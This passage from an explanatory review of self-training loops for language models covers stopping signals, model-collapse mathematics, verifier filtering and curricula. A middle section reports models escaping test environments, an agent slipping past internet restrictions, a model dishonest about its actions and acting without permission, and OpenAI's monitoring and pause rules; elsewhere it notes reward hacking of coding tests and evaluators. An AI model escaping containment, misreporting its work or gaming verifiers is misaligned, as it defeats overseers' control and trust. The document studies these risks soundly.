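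The rule also warned one round before the peak for a Llama model on MATH and for Qwen3-4B on Python exercises. When the loop switched from mathematics to programming partway through and the small model was still fitted to the last mathematics round, the warning came too late, two rounds after the peak. Refitting the small model on the first programming round restored the one-round warning.

Wang and colleagues did use labels to evaluate the rule's settings. They tried thresholds from 5% to 30% of the first-round gain and compared the resulting models on mathematics benchmarks, where average scores ranged from 52.5% to 53.6%. The choice of 10% seems to matter little in these experiments, but a developer without labels couldn't check whether it suits a different task.

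### What each signal requires

The experiments so far have tried five kinds of signal for deciding when to stop.

| Signal | What the developer needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Problems with known answers, kept out of training | Found nearly the best checkpoint in six loops, after two extra rounds of training |
| Training reward | Nothing extra | Fell with accuracy in Lin's long run; jumped while accuracy collapsed under majority voting |
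| KL divergence | A copy of the original model | Rose sharply during the majority-vote collapse, but not before it |
| Entropy | The model's token probabilities | Fluctuated without warning in the 15-round loop |
| Novelty | The text of two rounds and a small model | Fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked in six loops |

A rising reward indicates rising accuracy on the training problems only if the verifier is reliable. Even with a reliable verifier, KL divergence is ambiguous, because a model also moves away from its original behavior when it learns something useful.

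The model's token-level entropy gave no warning of the collapse, and neither did the variation in rewards or two measures of how varied the wording was. But when Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem and calculated the entropy over distinct lines of reasoning, it fell from 1.85 at the accuracy peak to 1.54 in round 8 and 1.17 in round 15.

Held-out accuracy remains the most direct evidence, and it need not require many labels. Shafayat and colleagues used only about 174 problems. A developer with few labels could monitor novelty, which is easy to measure, and check the held-out problems only when novelty suggests trouble. Using the held-out set less often would also keep it reliable for longer.

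### Stopping because of what a model does

A model can be unsafe to train further even while its accuracy is improving. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 because of what its models might do during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August slowdown. In July, isolated test environments had failed to contain OpenAI's models in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was also preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework.

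According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Before starting that run, it wanted more evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations that the model was aligned, meaning that it would act as its developers intend.

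OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping individual runs. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the concern arises. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

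Under OpenAI's rule, an unresolved alert is enough to stop training, whereas a developer who watches validation accuracy normally continues until there is evidence of decline. The stricter rule makes sense when another hour of training could do damage outside the company. An hour of overtraining wastes only computing time and can be undone by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

The August measures did not prevent another escape. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The report also covers OpenAI's separate decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done and more inclined to press ahead without permission.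 OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for new reinforcement learning runs, much as developers return to an earlier checkpoint after a collapse.

Measuring accuracy or novelty would not reliably catch such behavior, because an agent that leaves its test environment to look up an answer may score higher, and its transcript will look new the first time.

### Safety cases before further training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should also be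 able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

A safety case for a training run would have to cover how the model might change as well as its current behavior. Suppose a developer wants to continue training from a checkpoint that has passed every safety test. The results support a claim about that checkpoint, but the next 1,000 steps will change the model. The developer would also need evidence that monitoring would detect new misbehavior, that the environment would contain it, and that staff would stop the run in time. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, and says that new capabilities emerge in ways that make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

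Training appears to have restarted within about a month. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, includes a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. On November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also said frontier training should run without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm at that stage.

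These accounts come from the company that set the rules. As with choosing checkpoints by score, adjusting a model until it passes the same alignment tests would make the results overstate how aligned it is.

A company that pauses alone can also fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December 1, reports that OpenAI has proposed common rules for this reason. At each capability threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and what a developer would have to show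 to pass.

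## What mathematical accounts predict about repeated self-training

A few runs like Lin's can show that a loop improves and then gets worse, but not which part of the loop caused the decline. Mathematical accounts help because they reduce the loop to a few assumptions whose consequences can be derived exactly. In the simplest accounts, a model is refit to its own output with no verifier. Others add a verifier that makes mistakes, or have the model judge its own output.

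### Refitting a model to its own samples

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a decline over generations of models, in which each model's output pollutes the next one's training data. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that each generation trains only on unfiltered samples from the one before, with no original data.

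Suppose a developer draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a Gaussian, or bell curve) and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The developer then draws 100 numbers from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and repeats. The variance estimate is on average 1% too small, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean. The expected variance after $n$ rounds is therefore

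$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^n \sigma_0^2,$$

which is 61% of the original after 50 rounds and 37% after 100.

A typical run loses more variance than this, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs with unusually large variance pull up the average. The median run keeps only about 36% of its original variance after 50 rounds. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 60%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The median is the more useful figure for a developer, who usually has one run.

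*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. It also shows that, in a model that learns only how often each word occurs, a word that appears $\lambda$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. Over 50 rounds, a word that appears 500 times is nearly certain to survive, but one that appears ten times is guaranteed only an 18% chance. A word that is missing from one round's sample can never return, and the same would be true of a rare way of solving a problem.

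Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own continuations. Performance got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. Sampling error was probably not the only cause, because they generated the text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so narrows the output by itself.

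### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analyzed a loop in which each round's output joins the original data and all earlier output. Their proof covers linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. With $T$ examples per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

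$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

After 50 rounds, the error is 50 times its first-round value if each round's data replaces the previous data, but 1.63 times if the data accumulates, and with accumulation it never exceeds about 1.645 times. When data accumulates, the output of round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data at that point, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as the first round's noise does.

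Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small language models on children's stories. Test loss rose when they replaced the original data with generated text, but not when they added generated text to it. The benefit did not come from quantity alone, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when an equally large and growing amount of generated text replaced the original data. With image models, error rose slowly even when they kept the original data and added to it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

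*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this result. It proves that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions of the term in the literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on the mixture with training on the same amount of real data. An error that settles at 1.645 times its first-round level is bounded, but it is still higher than the error from training on real data.

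*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that in repeated Gaussian fitting, any fixed share of real data in each round is enough for the estimates to converge to the true values. But once more than half of each batch is synthetic, convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share rises. A developer who runs only ten rounds may therefore see little of this benefit.

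The regression result also assumes that each round's noise is independent and averages to zero, but a language model's mistakes in mathematics are often systematic. If it rounds 1.5 up to 2 in every round, the accumulated data contains the same mistake many times. None of these mathematical accounts includes a verifier, so they predict only how much a self-training loop degrades a model and cannot explain why STaR or ReST-EM produced improvements.

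### What repeated filtering adds

Suppose a verifier accepts correct traces with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A share $p$ of the model's attempts is correct, and training makes the model reproduce the accepted traces in exactly the proportions in which they appear. The new share $p'$ then satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f},$$

which is the formula used for STaR's filter, now applied every round. With $p = 0.4$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the odds of a correct attempt start at 2 to 3 and triple each time. Accuracy rises to 67% after one round, 86% after two and 95% after three.

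If $f$ exceeds $t$, the same formula predicts that accuracy will fall. With $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.9$, it drops from 40% to 31% after one round, 23% after two and 8% after five. Coding tests can cause this decline when a shortcut always passes and honest attempts often fail. In the earlier coding example, one round of filtering raised the share of shortcuts from 5% to 12%. If each round uses new problems and honest attempts still pass 40% of the time, the share grows to 25%, 45% and 67% over the next three rounds.

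The rise from 67% to 86% in the first example assumes that the verifier makes fresh mistakes every round. But an answer key or a fixed set of tests gives the same result for the same trace each time. With such a verifier, the idealized model writes only acceptable traces after one round, so the verifier accepts all of them in the next round and accuracy stays at 67%. Raising accuracy further requires a new source of information, such as a second verifier with different weaknesses.

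Uneven difficulty also lowers the maximum accuracy that self-training can reach. Suppose the model solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half never. Its average is again 40%, but the filter can improve accuracy only on the first half, so the average rises to 46%, then 49%, and never passes 50%. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a Gaussian generator is extremely unlikely to produce valid samples outside the regions it already samples most often.

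Exact learning is the least realistic assumption. With a perfect answer key, $f$ is zero, so one round should make every attempt correct on any problem the model ever solves. ReST-EM had an answer key for MATH but gained only about six points on new problems. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out the same mismatch between practice and theories that assume unlimited samples. A real training set is finite, and a model that fits it closely may still fail on new questions.

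Finally, $t$ and $f$ can change because the model adapts to the verifier. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the model learned phrases that persuaded its evaluator to approve wrong answers. This raised $f$, so a ratio measured before training would have been too optimistic.

### When the model is its own judge

Without an outside verifier, the possible gain depends on how well a model can recognize its own correct answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of the answers a model would keep minus the accuracy of all the answers it generates. In the notation above,

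$$\text{gap} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f} - p.$$

The gap is zero when $t = f$, however good the model is at solving problems. It also shrinks as the model improves. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the gap is 27 points when the model's accuracy is 40% but only 6 points when it is 90%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K for seven sizes of Qwen-1.5 model. The table covers three of their methods for choosing answers. In the first, the model reasons about an answer and then judges it yes or no. The second keeps roughly the top fifth of answers by a multiple-choice score. The third runs a five-round tournament between answers.

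| Parameters | Accuracy, in % | Gap, yes-or-no verdict | Gap, top fifth | Gap, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.8 | −5.6 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 3.1 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

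Most of these gaps are small, and the smallest model could gain almost nothing from judging its own answers. A negative gap means the kept answers were worse than average, so training on them would probably do harm. The 14-billion-parameter model had a gap of −5.6 or +3.2 depending on the method, so it is risky to assume that one form of self-checking works because another did. Larger models have fewer errors to remove. As a share of those errors, the yes-or-no gap rises unevenly from zero in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

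A developer can measure the gap before training with a few hundred labeled questions. But the measurement only describes the model's judgment at that time, so it can't be used to predict whether training will teach the model to deceive its own evaluator.

A theory by Audrey Huang and colleagues (not the R-Zero team) treats self-improvement as "sharpening". As Liu and colleagues summarize it, training moves probability towards the higher-quality answers that the model can already produce. This is risky when the model's own probabilities are used as the measure of quality. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three answers. One simple way to sharpen is to square these probabilities and rescale them to add up to 100%, which gives 66%, 24% and 11% after rounding. A second round gives 87%, 11% and 2%.

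If the first answer is right, the model has become much more reliable without learning anything new. If the second is right, pass@1 on that question falls from 30% to 11%, and pass@10 falls from 97% to about 70%. This kind of sharpening therefore raises average accuracy if the most probable answer is right often enough, but it makes the model worse on questions where that answer is wrong.

The experiments by Wu, Li and Liu fit this description well, because the earlier model could solve nearly all the newly solved problems within 64 attempts. ReST-EM fits less well, because training raised pass@k at every $k$ tested. It checked answers against a key, so training could reinforce a correct answer even when the model gave it a low probability. Sharpening by the model's own probabilities cannot do this.

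Sun and colleagues model how training progresses using the gap between a language model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves 40% of problems, its ability to verify solutions could raise that to 60%, and each round of training closes half of the remaining gap. Accuracy then rises to 50%, 55% and 57.5% over three rounds. The gains halve each round as accuracy approaches the 60% limit set by verification.

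Gains shrink in this way in many loops, including those with outside verifiers. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, which checked answers for correctness, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 9.0, 5.0 and 3.4 points in successive rounds. The model's own judgment cannot have limited those gains, so a curve that levels off is weak evidence for the solver-verifier account. A better test would be to measure the model's solving and verifying abilities after every round, since the account predicts that gains stop when the two meet.

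### Starting with easier problems

Liu and colleagues explain leveling off by the amount of data that passes the filter. Their model of a loop assumes a perfect check, so every accepted answer is correct. In each round, the model attempts $n$ questions once and trains on its correct answers. If its pass@1 is $x$, about $nx$ answers survive. Apart from a small correction, they prove that with high probability the next pass@1 is at least

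$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{B}{\sqrt{nx}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and $B$ depends on the range of models that training could produce and the confidence required. A better model gets more training examples, which improves the next guarantee.

With the invented values $\gamma = 0.1$ and $B/\sqrt{n} = 0.25$, the guarantee for a model that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 50%, 55% and 56% over successive rounds, then levels off at 57%. A model that starts at 8% gets too few correct answers, and its guarantee drops to 2%. One that starts at 70% is already above the 57% level, so its guarantee drops to 60%. With four times as many questions, the guarantee for the model that starts at 40% levels off at 76%. These are only lower bounds, so accuracy need not fall when the guarantee does.

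Accuracy did fall at both extremes in several of the experiments. The next table gives pass@1 on GSM8K and on an easier set of problems from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, before training and after three rounds.

| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 70.4 |
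| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 96.7 |

The GSM8K scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B starts at 27.5%, while the R-Zero paper reports 87.8% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. The test conditions probably stopped the models from reasoning properly or answering in a readable form, so part of the gains may reflect formatting. A cleaner experiment kept the model fixed and varied the difficulty of its task, which was to find the shortest path through a network. Accuracy tended to fall when the tasks were too easy for the model and became unstable when they were too hard.

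The number of questions also affected the results. With 2,400 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B improved by 3.2 points over three rounds. With 600, it lost 5.9 points in the first round and finished 4.1 points below its starting score. At its initial accuracy, 600 questions would yield only about 165 correct answers. With 2,400 questions, sampling up to 16 answers per question instead of one increased the gain from 3.2 to 5.3 points.

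The theory also predicts that a curriculum moving from easy to hard problems has a better guarantee than a fixed mixture when the steps in difficulty are moderate and each round has enough questions. Liu and colleagues compared six schedules on ten kinds of problem. For nine of them, the best schedule was a partial curriculum, which kept some problems of every difficulty in each round. Four of the six schedules were partial, though, so chance would favor a partial one. The size of the effect on some arithmetic tasks is more convincing. On long additions and subtractions, a mostly staged curriculum beat the fixed mixture by 17 points and a fully staged one beat it by 11.

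Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, took much smaller steps. They trained a model with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, with the digits in reverse order. In each round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and they trained it on those unchecked answers along with the original data and the answers from earlier rounds. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit numbers.

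Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds, so errors must be very rare in each round. If 1% of answers went wrong in each round and the damage carried over, accuracy would end at $0.99^{84}$, or 43%. A crude filter that accepts correct answers ten times as often as wrong ones would cut the error rate to about 0.1% and raise final accuracy to 92%. Weak filters can therefore be enough when a model is already right nearly all the time. Without filtering, training on multiplication and mazes failed because errors accumulated. Filtering by answer length and majority vote let the model keep improving.

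Those failures also show a limit of accumulating data. Lee and colleagues kept all the original correct examples, but these covered only the easier problems and could not correct mistakes on longer ones. The newest answers also made up half of each round's training, so their errors did not fade as errors do in the linear regression proof.

### How the predictions fit the earlier runs

No account fits all the earlier results.

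| Run and outcome | Refitting without a filter | Repeated filtering | The model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM on MATH: test accuracy rose about six points | Cannot explain a gain | Right direction, but predicts too much | Does not apply, because an answer key judged the solutions |
| Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math: up 21.4 points | Cannot explain a gain | Predicts no change | Fits if training strengthened good habits |
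| Majority votes on DAPO: a rise, then sudden collapse | Predicts gradual narrowing | Explains the rise | Explains the rise and predicts leveling off |
| Coding tests that shortcuts can pass: shortcuts spread | Makes no prediction | Fits, with $f$ above $t$ | Does not apply |
| Fifteen rounds of self-training: pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6% | Right direction, probably too slow | Predicts decline only if $f$ exceeds $t$ | Fits the lower pass@8 |

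Sampling error alone seems too slow to explain the fifteen-round decline. R-Zero's Challenger writes 8,000 questions per round, and in the Gaussian example, samples of that size would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.2% over 15 rounds. The comparison is imperfect because a language model has to retain many separate methods, each with its own small sample. If a loop keeps ten correct solutions to a problem, a method that the model uses in a tenth of its correct solutions will be missing from all ten 35% of the time. Sharpening is still the more likely cause of such a large loss, although the theory does not explain why pass@1 eventually fell as well.

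In ReST-EM, restarting from the original model each round gave a better HumanEval score than continuing from the latest model, which lends some support to the advice to keep original data. Restarting preserves what the original model learned from human text, even when the new training set contains only generated solutions.

In Ding and colleagues' run with a reward based only on answers, accuracy rose while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Filtering explains why that share stayed steady. Among right answers, an answer key accepts sound and flawed traces equally often, so its ratio is 1 and the formula predicts no change.

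A random reward also has a ratio of 1, so the formula cannot account for Qwen2.5-Math's 21-point gain. Sharpening could produce such a gain if training favored a habit that was already common and useful, such as reasoning in code. But it doesn't explain why a random reward would favor that habit, the question the clipping experiments left open.

None of the accounts predicts the sudden fall under majority voting. They treat each question separately, so once all the attempts at a question agree, there is nothing left to select and training should stop. In the DAPO run, the model instead learned to give the same answer to every question, so its attempts always agreed. Predicting this requires an account of how learning on one question changes the answers to others. Lee and colleagues may have avoided the problem because they stored the votes as training labels instead of rewarding agreement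 directly, and kept correct examples in every round.

Lin's coding runs are also hard to explain with the filtering account, since a test suite that rejects nearly all wrong programs should not make a model worse. The finite-sample theory fits them better. Each of Lin's steps used 16 attempts at a single problem, which is far too little data for any guarantee. But the lack of a guarantee does not mean the theory predicts a collapse, and each step also changed the model much less than a full round of fine-tuning does.
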